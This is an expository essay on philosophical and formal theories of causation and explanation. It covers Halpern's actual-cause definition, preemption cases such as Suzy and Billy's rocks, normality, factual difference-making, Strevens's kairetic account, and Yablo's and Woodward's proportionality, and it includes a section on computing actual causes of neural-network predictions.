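Many earlier philosophers required a cause to raise the probability of its effect, at least when other causes were held constant. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, thinks they did so because they lacked an adequate theory of confounding. Combat makes post-traumatic stress more likely for many soldiers but may make it less likely for a few, by preparing them for later stress. Philosophers used to argue about whether combat was a positive cause in such cases. The interventionist test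 requires only that the probability change, and researchers can separately study how much it changes, in which direction and for whom.

### Why so many variables pass

Marcellesi argues in *Interventionism* that on one reading of Woodward's 2003 definition of a direct cause, almost anything would count as one. The definition requires a possible intervention that would change the effect, and by "possible" Woodward means logically or conceptually possible. A world where giving people birth control pills changes whether they have epilepsy involves no contradiction, so the definition seems to count the pill as a cause of epilepsy.

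Interventionists can reply that the definition should be about what would happen in our world if someone intervened, as the wording of (M*) suggests, but Marcellesi thinks the objection still applies. If they appeal to laws of nature to say which possibilities count, they give up one of the main attractions of their account, and if they appeal to the causal model, the definition becomes circular. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to define causation, but much less so for someone who already has a well-supported model and wants to know which of its variables explain an outcome, because the model's equations determine what each intervention would do.

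Even on the intended reading, a great many variables pass the test. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) gives the example of a forest fire that started when someone threw away a lit cigarette after a drought. The cigarette, the drought and the oxygen in the air are all causes of the fire, and all pass, though the police will be more interested in the cigarette and meteorologists in the drought. Omissions also pass, such as a ranger's failure to put the cigarette out, and so do earlier events, such as the smoker's decision to go for a walk. Each of these causes also has many descriptions. The cigarette was lit, it was burning at a certain temperature, and it was of a certain brand, and one can turn any of these facts into a variable that passes by choosing suitable alternatives.

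Oxygen makes as big a difference to a fire as the cigarette that started it, because there would have been no fire without either. So we can't single out the cigarette by keeping only the variables that make the biggest difference. There is also more than one way to measure how good a cause is. Lüchinger compares a measure of how strongly a cause and its effect change each other's probabilities with a measure of specificity, meaning how much control the cause gives over the effect. He finds that the two do not always rise and fall together, so rankings based on them could differ.

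Lightning is also a difference-maker for forest fires. It passes the test for this forest even if there was no lightning on the day it burned, because a strike on a day when nobody had dropped a cigarette would have started a fire.

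## Finding what made the difference in a single case

An actual cause must have occurred, so lightning cannot have started this fire if there was none on the day the forest burned. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis based an account of actual causes on a further test, which lawyers call the but-for test: whether E would have failed to happen if C had not happened. The lit cigarette passes this test because the forest would not have burned without it.

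What made the difference can depend on how one describes the outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses a forest that would have caught fire in May if it had not rained heavily in April. Because of the rain, it burned in June instead. The rain caused the forest to burn in June rather than in May, but did not cause it to burn rather than not burn, because there would have been a fire either way.

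### When a backup cause is waiting

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther take such redundant causes to refute the simple but-for account.

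Lewis's own account handles some of these cases, because he counts C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. In Hitchcock's example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Although the death does not depend on the trainee pulling the trigger, it does depend on his bullet being in flight, because by then the supervisor has held her fire. The bullet being in flight depends in turn on the trainee pulling the trigger.

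There is no such chain from Suzy's throw to the shattering, because until the moment of impact Billy's rock is on its way and would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had somehow missed. Also, if every such chain were causation, too many things would count as causes. In the example of the train whose two possible tracks lead to the same station, the arrival depends on the train's being on the right-hand track, which depends on the lever, so the lever would count as a cause of the arrival.

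A causal model can represent the difference between Suzy and Billy if it has variables for which rock hits the intact bottle:

Suzy hits := Suzy throws

Billy hits := Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)

Shatters := max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "max" takes the larger of two values. When both children throw, Suzy hits = 1, Billy hits = 0 and Shatters = 1. After do(Suzy throws = 0), Suzy hits falls to 0, Billy hits rises to 1 and Shatters stays at 1. The but-for test fails because Suzy's throw affects the bottle along two routes that cancel out. It produces her hit and prevents Billy's, as with the contraceptive pill.

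The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had developed a definition of actual causation with Pearl to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. Let X be one or more variables and x their actual values. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken other values while those variables kept their actual values.
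3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

To apply the definition to Suzy, we hold Billy hits at its actual value, 0. Then do(Suzy throws = 0) makes Suzy hits 0 and the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because holding variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on it. Suzy hits is actually 1, and as long as it stays at 1, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

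Any single factor that passes the but-for test also passes Halpern's, because the set of variables held fixed can be empty. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that holding variables at their actual values may look ad hoc at first, but defend it because the same technique isolates an effect along a single route. Here it removes the route by which Suzy's throw stops Billy's rock from hitting.

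Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to take values they did not actually have. Suzy's throw would then make a difference if Billy had not thrown, but Billy's would also make a difference if Suzy had not thrown. The definition therefore needed further conditions to exclude Billy's throw, and these proved hard to get right. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of death because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. Halpern's version doesn't count it, since neither of those things happened.

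The answer still depends on the variables. In a model whose only equation is Shatters := max(Suzy throws, Billy throws), the two throws play the same role, so no definition based only on the equations could single out Suzy's. To find the actual cause, we need to know something about how the outcome came about.

### Two causes at once

If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the one-line model is the right one. Philosophers call this overdetermination. With both throws at 1, changing one throw leaves Shatters at 1 whether or not we hold the other fixed. Changing both gives 0. On Halpern's definition, the cause is therefore the pair of throws, and each throw is only part of a cause. (A neural network that carries the same signal in two places can raise a similar problem.)

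The earlier versions count each throw as a cause. Halpern acknowledges that this is closer to how people talk, but these versions also count a match and lightning as causes of a forest fire whether each was enough to start it or both were needed. On his definition, each is a cause only if both were needed. In his example of an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single vote made a difference, but she would have lost by 9 to 10 if eight of her supporters had switched sides. The votes of any eight supporters therefore form a cause, and each of the 17 votes is part of one.

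Adding variables can turn part of a cause into a whole one. Suppose the model of the fire has separate variables for a fire from lightning only, from the match only, and from both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire of any kind, so the lightning alone is a cause. Halpern thinks this is reasonable if we care about how the fire started. But if "both" just means that there was lightning and a match, the variables aren't distinct, and we should not use them together. The larger model makes sense if "both" stands for something more, such as a hotter fire.

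It seems to matter little for explanation whether we call each throw a cause or part of a cause. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of the throws had been missing, but not if both had been. Someone who knows this understands why it shattered, whichever description they use.

### What is normal

An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, not knowing this, puts in an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. The equation is

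Survives := max(Antidote, 1 − Poison)

The equation for the victim's survival has the same form as the equation for two simultaneous rocks, with the absence of poison in place of one of the throws. Halpern's definition therefore makes the antidote part of a cause of the victim's survival. Yet most people would say the antidote did nothing, because there was no poison for it to counteract.

If two cases have the same equations but deserve different verdicts, the verdicts must depend on something besides the equations. Halpern (2008) drew this conclusion in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* and added assumptions about what happens by default. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) ranks possible situations by how normal they are. On this approach, the hypothetical situation used to show that something is a cause must be at least as normal as what actually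 happened. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine that the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing, which is less normal than what happened. To show that the two throws mattered, we only have to imagine that nobody throws a rock, which is at least as normal as what happened.

The ranking also helps with the train example. In the model with a separate variable for each track, the lever counts as a cause of the arrival if we hold the left track empty. Halpern excludes that scenario because a train staying off the left track when the switch points there is abnormal.

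Halpern and Pass describe a harder case, in which Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could disarm by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. If he had stayed and entered the right code, it would not have exploded, so Halpern's definition on its own counts his running away as a cause. This is absurd if Bob had no idea what the code was, but reasonable if he knew it, or if it had only one digit and he could try again. The equation linking the code to the explosion can be the same in all these cases, but they differ in how seriously we should take the possibility of his entering the right code.

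"Normal" can mean usual, morally required or working as designed, and these senses can conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which of them should affect causal judgments. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) accepts that normality affects these judgments but argues for representing norms separately. People who disagree about what is normal may therefore disagree about the actual cause even if they accept the same equations. It helps to state assumptions about normality separately from the model, as with assumptions about which possibilities are serious.

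### What the asker already knows

Halpern and Pearl argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what the asker already knows. They use an example from Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job might want to know how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer might need to hear only about his job. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the asker is unsure of and that, if true, would be a cause of the outcome in every situation the asker considers possible.

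Halpern and Pass give a more recent version. X = x explains an outcome for someone who considers a certain set of situations possible if:

1. In each of those situations where X = x and the outcome both hold, some part of X = x is a cause of the outcome, or part of one.
2. In each of those situations, setting X to x would produce the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.
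4. X = x and the outcome both hold in at least one of those situations.

The explanation is nontrivial if, in some situation the asker considers possible, the outcome holds but X = x does not, so the asker has something to learn.

Suppose the asker thinks there are three possibilities: both children threw and Suzy's rock arrived first, both threw and Billy's arrived first, or only Suzy threw. "Suzy threw" fails the first condition because it isn't a cause if Billy's rock arrived first, and "Billy threw" fails it because it isn't a cause if Suzy's rock did. "Both threw" meets all the conditions, so it is the explanation, even though only one throw was the actual cause.

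Now suppose the asker doesn't know who threw, but knows that if both children threw, their rocks arrived together. "Suzy threw" is then an explanation, and so is "Billy threw". "Both threw" isn't one, because it includes more than is needed. When the rocks hit together, the cause is the pair of throws, but an explanation needs to mention only one.

Many everyday explanations meet these conditions only approximately. We normally accept that Victoria got her tan on holiday in the Canary Islands, although the weather there might have been cloudy and she might have visited a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that it accounts for the tan, given that she went. If the asker is 90 per cent sure that it was sunny there, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

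A partial explanation can score highly on this measure and still be unhelpful. If the asker thinks there is a tiny chance that a forest fire burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire but has little explanatory power. If the asker is certain that there was oxygen, it cannot be part of an explanation. But oxygen is a cause of the fire whatever anybody knows. The definition therefore seems best read as an account of which causes are worth telling someone, after the causes themselves have been identified without reference to the asker.

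### The dispute over factual difference-making

In the but-for test, we suppose that C did not happen and ask whether E would still have happened. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther think this is the wrong supposition to start from. In 2025 they proposed a test they call factual difference-making, in which we set aside whether C and E happened, then suppose that C did and ask whether E follows. Günther's *Factual Difference-Making* (2024) presents it as an alternative that avoids the problem of redundant causes.

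Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, sets out the full definition. Suppose C and E both happened. C caused E if we can keep some of the facts and some of the equations in such a way that:

1. What we keep leaves open whether C and E happened.
2. Keeping any more of the facts would settle C or E.
3. If we fix the kept facts by intervention and add C, E follows.
4. We have kept the equation for every variable downstream of C.
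5. Any fact we gave up about a variable neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its opposite.

A fact is deviant if it departs from a default. Andreas and Günther treat events as more deviant than absences unless moral norms or other information change this ranking.

To apply the test to Suzy, we keep the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. We have to give up the fact that he threw, because the two together imply that Suzy's rock hit. If we suppose that she threw, it follows that her rock hit and the bottle shattered, so her throw is a cause. For Billy, we keep the same fact and suppose that he threw. Nothing follows about the bottle, because we have left open whether Suzy threw, so his throw is not a cause. If the two rocks hit together, we keep no facts, and either throw is enough to shatter the bottle. Unlike Halpern's definition, this one counts each throw as a cause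 in its own right.

Andreas and Günther take such results as a reason to stop thinking of causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Beckers replies that their definition is equivalent both to one of their own regularity accounts and to a counterfactual account. On a regularity account, a cause belongs to a set of actual conditions that is just sufficient for the effect, given the laws. The regularity account Beckers refers to differs from their definition only in the first two conditions, where it requires that what we keep not imply E and places no requirement on C.

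By the third condition, what we keep implies E once we add C, so if it implied C, it would also imply E. Everything we keep is true, and C and E both happened, so what we keep cannot imply that either did not happen. Therefore, if what we keep does not imply E, it leaves both C and E open.

The counterfactual version instead requires that what we keep not imply E when we suppose that C did not happen. If it did, it would imply E on its own, since it also implies E when C happens. So all three definitions agree about every case in every model of this kind.

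Ackermans (2025) had already proved the definition equivalent to a partly counterfactual one in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*. He also gives a fully counterfactual theory that agrees with it on every case Andreas and Günther discuss, but not on some more complicated ones. He adds that people imagine things going differently all the time, but an event that neither happens nor fails to happen is hard to imagine.

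Beckers grants that two equivalent definitions could still differ about which facts are more fundamental, but points out that Andreas and Günther argue for their approach mainly from its verdicts on examples. An equivalent counterfactual definition gives the same verdicts, so those verdicts cannot count against counterfactual accounts in general.

His other argument is about the verdicts themselves. In the case of the trainee assassin, the victim dies if either person shoots, and the supervisor shoots if she is ready to and the trainee doesn't:

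Supervisor shoots := Supervisor ready × (1 − Trainee shoots)

The simplest model of the train has the same structure, except that it has no variable for readiness, because the train takes the left track whenever nobody pulls the lever. In their earlier papers, Andreas and Günther relied on this difference to explain why the trainee's shot is a cause and pulling the lever is not. But other philosophers have modelled the train with extra variables, and the recent definitions give the right result for these models only with the fifth condition, about deviance.

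Beckers tests this condition with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to take over. The equations are the same as for the assassins. To count the trainee's action as a cause, we have to set aside the fact that the supervisor was ready, and the fifth condition allows this only if readiness is deviant. Readiness to murder is deviant, but we expect a supervising surgeon to be ready to help. The definition therefore implies that the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not save the patient.

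This is a strong objection, because the surgeon who operated plainly did save the patient. On Halpern's definition without a normality ranking, both trainees count as causes, because we can hold fixed the fact that the supervisor did not act. Judgments about what is normal may help exclude an idle antidote as a cause, but in these two cases they should not decide whether someone's action had an effect.

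### Strevens's alternative

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens's kairetic account has two stages. The first is to collect the physical influences on an event and derive the event from them, following the direction of causation. The second is to remove every premise the derivation does not need and weaken the rest as far as possible.

Suppose a rock breaks a window. With invented numbers, the full derivation might have these premises:

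- The rock has a mass of 0.2 kg.
- It hits the pane at 15 metres per second.
- A passing truck is shaking the pane slightly.
- A rock breaks this pane if its momentum, or mass times speed, is more than 1 kg m/s.

The rock's momentum is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the window breaks. The truck affects exactly how the cracks spread, but we can derive that the window breaks without mentioning it, so we remove it. We can also replace the rock's mass and speed with the weaker premise that its momentum was more than 1. We can't weaken this to "a rock hit the pane", because a gentle tap would not have broken the pane. The premises that remain are the explanation of why the window broke. If we had asked why it broke into exactly these pieces, we would have kept the truck in the explanation.

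Halpern's definition identifies causes among a given set of variables. Strevens's procedure also determines how specifically to describe the cause, and it explains why idealised models can be harmless, since a false assumption about something that makes no difference to the outcome does not spoil the explanation.

Without a further constraint, however, weakening goes too far. A sonic boom can also break a window, so we could replace the premise about the rock with "either a rock hit the pane with a momentum of more than 1, or there was a strong enough sonic boom". This is weaker and still implies that the window broke. To rule out such premises, Strevens requires premises to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways for a premise to be true must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. The new premise fails this requirement because a rock's impact and a sonic boom are not close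 neighbours, as impacts by slightly different rocks are.

It is not always clear how to apply this requirement. To avoid counting the later of two rock throws as a cause, Strevens seems to have to deny that the throws are neighbours, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. Yet he treats aircraft wings made of different materials as neighbours. Neither judgment is obviously wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we have no systematic way of making them.

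Cohesion is also a problem for sciences whose generalisations cover very different things. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, change over time:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here a is the rate at which the prey multiply, b is how often each predator catches them, c is how much the predators gain from eating them, and d is the rate at which the predators die. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the prey decline whenever there are more than 0.5/0.01 = 50 predators. We can then explain a fall in the number of zebras by saying there were 80 lions. The same equations apply to spiders and flies, which are nothing like lions and zebras in terms of fundamental physics.

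Strevens replies that scientists often explain within a framework, a set of things they take for granted. An ecologist can assume that predators catch prey at a certain rate without explaining how. The cohesion requirement does not apply to these assumptions, so the explanation is acceptable, though it would in principle be deeper if it included the mechanism. Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists don't seem to regard these explanations as shallow.

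The number of lions explains why the zebras declined rather than increased, and the existence of spiders has no bearing on that. A framework seems adequate for explaining the decline. But Strevens is right that we still need to explain why such different animals follow the same equations.

Physicists have answered a question of this second kind without appealing to cohesion. Magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, the conditions at which, for example, a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Physicists can use a technique called renormalisation to show that most physical details make no difference to this behaviour, while features such as symmetry and the number of spatial dimensions do. This looks very much like Strevens's removal of unnecessary premises, but it doesn't obviously show that magnets and fluids are neighbours in the sense he requires.

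A framework helps less here, because it takes the details for granted, whereas renormalisation shows that they are irrelevant. Cohesion could be defended by treating the systems as neighbours in symmetry and dimension, but then it would no longer depend on fine physical detail. Some philosophers also argue that renormalisation explanations are not causal. The removal step therefore survives these objections better than cohesion, though without cohesion Strevens needs another way to exclude "a rock or a sonic boom".

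### Actual causes of a classifier's prediction

Strevens's procedure starts from fundamental physics, whereas Halpern's definition needs only a set of equations, so a computer can apply it. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses Halpern's definition to explain the predictions of neural networks whose inputs affect one another. A causal model describes how the inputs are related, and the trained network replaces the equation for the outcome.

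In their example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, and scores 0.66. Changing high expenses to low lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Removing the negative cashflow does not by itself bring the score below 0.5, because in the model this change also gives the applicant unsecured exposure. If we remove the negative cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value, as we did with Billy's rock, the score falls below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is also a cause.

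This second result depends on a questionable equation. In the model, an exception reverses the usual rule. Negative cashflow without a guarantor usually produces unsecured exposure, but this applicant is an exception. The equation therefore implies that she would have unsecured exposure if her cashflow were not negative, which is hard to believe of a real person.

To find every cause, the method tries sets of inputs in order of size and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. Each input can belong to the set, keep its actual value or follow its equation, so the number of combinations grows roughly as 3ⁿ for n inputs and reaches about 23 trillion for 28. The method saves time by calculating upper and lower limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations. It discards a group if the prediction stays the same throughout and accepts the set as a cause if the prediction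 changes throughout. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

In tests on artificial models, this method found all the causes within three minutes for up to 28 inputs, while checking every combination became too slow beyond 20. Of the 115 completed runs, 69 per cent had more than one cause and 18 per cent had none. Treating the inputs as independent recovered only a third of the true causes. Most of the wrong answers were sets larger than necessary, because this approach ignored how changing one input would affect others.

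Strobel and colleagues also trained a network on records from the main US food-assistance programme to flag households whose benefits might be wrong. For the flagged households they examined, the median number of causes was 23. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 15 per cent of the causes were spurious according to their causal model. Even 23 causes are too many for a useful explanation, so someone would still have to choose among them.

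The variables are also not all distinct, because ten of the twenty inputs follow from the other ten by the programme's rules. For example, one input records whether a household has an elderly or disabled member, which follows by definition from the inputs that record whether it has an elderly member and whether it has a disabled one. The network receives these as separate numbers, so one could change one while holding the others fixed, but the result might describe a household that could not exist. The method also requires yes-or-no inputs and a causal model supplied in advance.

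An actual cause of a network's prediction need not be a cause of the predicted outcome. This network was right about 62.8 per cent of households, while always giving the more common answer would have been right about 60.3 per cent. What caused the network to flag a household may therefore have little to do with why that household's benefits were wrong.

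## Choosing how specific the stated cause should be

Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. The picture's weight caused the fall, but we could say that it fell because it weighed 32 pounds, because it weighed more than 20 pounds, or because it weighed something. Nobody favors the third statement. Philosophers disagree about which of the other two is better, and about whether the worse one is false, true but a poor explanation, or merely misleading.

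### Required and enough

Yablo's definition of proportionality has two halves. A cause C is proportional to an effect E if C was both required for E and enough for it, in these senses:

- C was required if, for any more general property, E would not have happened had that property been present without C.
- C was enough if, for any more specific version of C, E would still have happened had C been present without it.

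In the pigeon example, being red was both required and enough for the peck. Being scarlet was also enough, since the exact shade of scarlet made no difference, but it was not required, because the bird would have pecked at a target in another shade of red. Being coloured was required but not enough, because the bird would not have pecked at a target that was not red.

Under this definition, the proportional cause can also be the more specific one. If the trainer had taught the bird to peck only at scarlet, being scarlet would have been the proportional cause, and being red would not have been enough to make the bird peck.

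*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey, separates three views of what proportionality is for. Some philosophers treat it as a condition on causation, so the claim that the target's being scarlet caused the peck is false. Others, including Woodward, treat it as a virtue of explanations, so the claim is true but explains less. Thomas Bontly and others attribute it to how people communicate. If a friend tells you that the bird pecked because the target was scarlet, you will assume that the shade mattered, since otherwise your friend could have said "red". Yablo's own position isn't obvious. In 2018 Woodward wrote that Yablo does not make proportionality necessary for a causal claim to be true, but in a later essay, *Proportionality*, Woodward describes him as counting the claim about scarlet as false.

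In that essay, Woodward also cites experiments by the psychologists Lien and Cheng (2000) in which considerations like proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgments. These results can't settle which of the three views is right, because we should expect people to prefer "red" on any of them.

### Proportionality as a condition on causation

In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed a definition of causation that has proportionality as a consequence. On their definition, F causes G if two claims are true:

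1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

To assess these claims, we look at the situations with F that are most like the actual one, and at the situations without F that are most like it. Lewis used almost the same pair of claims in 1973, but he held that no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself. This makes the first claim automatically true whenever F and G both happened. List and Menzies allow other situations to be just as close, so the first claim can fail. The bird that pecks only at scarlet is an example. If the trainer could just as easily have held up a crimson target, it is false that the bird would peck if the target were red, so the target's being red is not a cause of the pecking.

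For the usual pigeon, the second claim determines which property caused the peck. If the target had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and the bird would have pecked anyway. So being scarlet did not cause the peck, but being red did. List and Menzies call this downward exclusion, because the higher-level cause (red) excludes the lower-level one (scarlet).

They use their definition against Kim's argument about mental causes. That argument depends on the principle that if one property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can cause the effect. Being red supervenes on being scarlet, and being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, yet on their definition being red is the cause. Similarly, a monkey's intention to reach for something could cause its arm to move even though the exact pattern of firing in its brain did not. This holds only if the arm would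 still have moved had a slightly different pattern realised the same intention.

The result depends on which alternatives are close. If the only other target in the room is blue, the bird would not have pecked had the target not been scarlet, so being red and being scarlet both count as causes. This reply also leaves one version of Kim's argument unanswered. One could argue that the firing pattern makes the intention redundant simply because it is sufficient for the movement, even if it is not a difference-maker.

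One advantage of the strict view is that it helps with an old puzzle about chains of causes. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes a detonator with his left hand, and a bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push with his left hand, and his pushing caused the explosion, but it seems wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion. If causes must be proportional, these two claims don't form a chain, because the bite caused him to push with his left hand, while the cause of the explosion was that he pushed the detonator, whichever hand he used.

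But the philosopher Neil McDonnell objects that the strict view makes many ordinary causal claims false. We say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates to die, that Suzy's throwing a rock broke the window, and that the dog's bark woke the baby. But a different poison would also have killed Socrates, a brick would have broken the window, and a slammed door would have woken the baby, so none of these causes was required. List and Menzies could reply that no other poison was available. But Yablo's story doesn't include an available crimson target either, and List and Menzies still conclude that the target's being scarlet was not a cause.

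McDonnell's other example is a case of preemption. Suzy picks up the only rock and throws it at a window, and if she hadn't, Billy would have. The window would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but not if neither child had thrown. So on List and Menzies's definition, a child's throw broke the window but Suzy's throw did not. This is clearly wrong, and it would make it hard to blame anyone in particular.

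The usual remedy is to hold fixed that Billy did not throw. McDonnell argues that we should then also hold fixed that the target was not crimson when we ask what would have happened if it had not been scarlet. If we rule out the other shades of red in the same way, a target that was not scarlet would not have been red. The bird would not have pecked, so being scarlet is a cause after all.

Jennifer McDonald defends the strict view. She first replies that every causal claim presupposes a range of possibilities. Someone told only that Socrates drank hemlock and died will assume, as people do in any conversation, that nothing relevant has been left out, and so will compare drinking hemlock with not drinking it. Relative to those two possibilities, drinking hemlock is proportional to his death. McDonnell and Weslake deny that ordinary judgments depend on context in this way, because people agree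 that the hemlock killed Socrates without needing to know what else he might have drunk.

Her second reply is better, because it uses a check that the variables must pass anyway. Since drinking hemlock and eating it belong in separate variables, we can hold fixed that he did not eat any, and his death then depends on whether he drank. This also answers McDonnell's point about Suzy, because Suzy's throw and Billy's are separate variables, so we may hold one fixed while changing the other. We may not do this with scarlet and crimson, which are values of the same variable.

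McDonald's view still has some odd results. Suppose the jailer had enough money for either hemlock leaves or a hemlock drink but not both, so that Socrates would have eaten the leaves if he had not had the drink. On her view, the cause of his death was then his consuming hemlock, not his drinking it. "Consuming" may well be the better word here, but it is hard to believe that the drink did not kill him. If proportionality is a virtue of explanations, we can prefer "consuming" without denying that the drink killed him. McDonnell also favours this view, but points out that proportionality can then no longer show that the brain state was not a cause.

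### Woodward's condition (P)

Woodward applies proportionality to variables and allows it to come in degrees. Under his 2010 condition (P), an explanation should (a) convey "accurate information about the conditions under which alternative states of the effect" occur and (b) convey "only such information". By (b) he means that no two values of the cause variable should go with the same value of the effect. Franklin-Hall takes (a) and (b) together to require a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect.

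A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails (a), because it wrongly implies that a crimson target would have stopped the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade can meet (a) if an equation links each shade of red to pecking and every other shade to not pecking. But it fails (b), because changing the target from taupe to cyan doesn't affect whether the bird pecks. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both.

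Shapiro and Sober's example, in which two values of X give the same value of Y, is a problem for (b). One function of this kind is

Y := (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6

If X is 3 or 22, one of the brackets is 0 and Y is 6. When X is 3, it causes Y to be 6 without being required in Yablo's sense, and the variable X fails (b) because 22 gives the same result. To meet (b), we would have to merge the two values and say that Y was 6 because X was either 3 or 22, which is no improvement. Many good scientific equations also give the same output for different inputs. Shapiro and Sober were arguing against proportionality as a condition on causation, but Woodward agrees that their example counts equally against (b).

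Franklin-Hall's first counterexample shows that (P) is also too weak. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the effect one to one, since the bird pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. It therefore satisfies (P) just as well as a variable with the values "red" and "not red", though it leaves out crimson, green and every other colour.

The same point applies to causes other than colour. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever someone puts a weight of at least 20 grams on its back, and the actual weight is 30 grams. A variable with the values "30 grams" and "10 grams" satisfies (P) just as well as one with the values "at least 20 grams" and "less than 20 grams". For any event that depends on something, we can construct such a variable by pairing the exact state of the cause, in as much detail as we like, with any one exact state that would have prevented the event. So (P) can't explain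 why "red" is a better answer than "scarlet".

### Red or tickled or fed

An obvious remedy is to require exhaustive variables, which rules out "scarlet" and "cyan" as the only values. Franklin-Hall replies that this goes too far in the other direction. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. We can define a variable, Any, that is 1 if at least one of these things happens or the target is red, and 0 if none of them does. The equation is then

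Pecks := Any

The values match one to one, and Any covers more of the ways pecking might come about than a colour variable does. So the best explanation seems to be that the pigeon pecked because it saw a red target or was fed, tickled or stimulated.

The problem is quite general, because almost every event could have come about in more than one way. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. By the same reasoning, they should instead say that the number of foxes rose, or there was a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. No scientist gives explanations like this, because they provide almost no information about what happened.

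Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could favour a more specific cause than Any. A red target makes the bird peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. Food may need moving air to carry the smell. The equation for Any holds only if all these conditions are met, so it is less stable than the equation for colour alone. But one can build the conditions into the variable, so that it is 1 if the target is red, there is enough light and the nerves are intact, or if there is food and the air is moving, and so on. No change in background conditions could then disrupt the equation. This variable is even stranger than Any, yet it does as well as possible on one-to-one matching, exhaustiveness and stability.

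She concludes that the problem is letting nearly anything count as a variable. One solution would be to admit only natural properties, those that reflect real divisions in the world. Woodward wants to avoid metaphysical assumptions of this kind, and naturalness might not give the right answers anyway. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a pigeon that pecks at red and at yellow. Suppose physicists discovered that red and yellow things, and only those, reflect a special kind of photon that the bird's eyes cannot detect. "Red or yellow" would then be a fairly natural property, but it would not explain the pecking any better.

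The philosopher John Campbell proposes another solution: prefer variables that people can already manipulate. We can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so we explain their behaviour in psychological terms. But this solution would make the best explanation depend on our technology.

### Woodward's reply and the revised condition

Woodward answers that Any runs together several distinct variables. The bird can see a red target with or without being tickled, and with or without being fed. Leaving out the electric current for simplicity, the model should therefore be

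Pecks := max(Red, Tickled, Fed)

Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose someone blindfolds the pigeon. Red no longer has any effect, but tickling and feeding work as before, so the equation becomes

Pecks := max(Tickled, Fed)

The model with Any has only one arrow, from Any to Pecks, so it cannot represent a change that breaks one pathway and leaves the others intact. As a result, it can be used to answer fewer what-if questions than the model with three variables. Woodward adds that scientists already separate causes in this way, since someone predicting pecking statistically would normally give each of these causes its own term in the equation. The reply also applies to Franklin-Hall's stranger variable, because whether the light is on is distinct from the target's colour.

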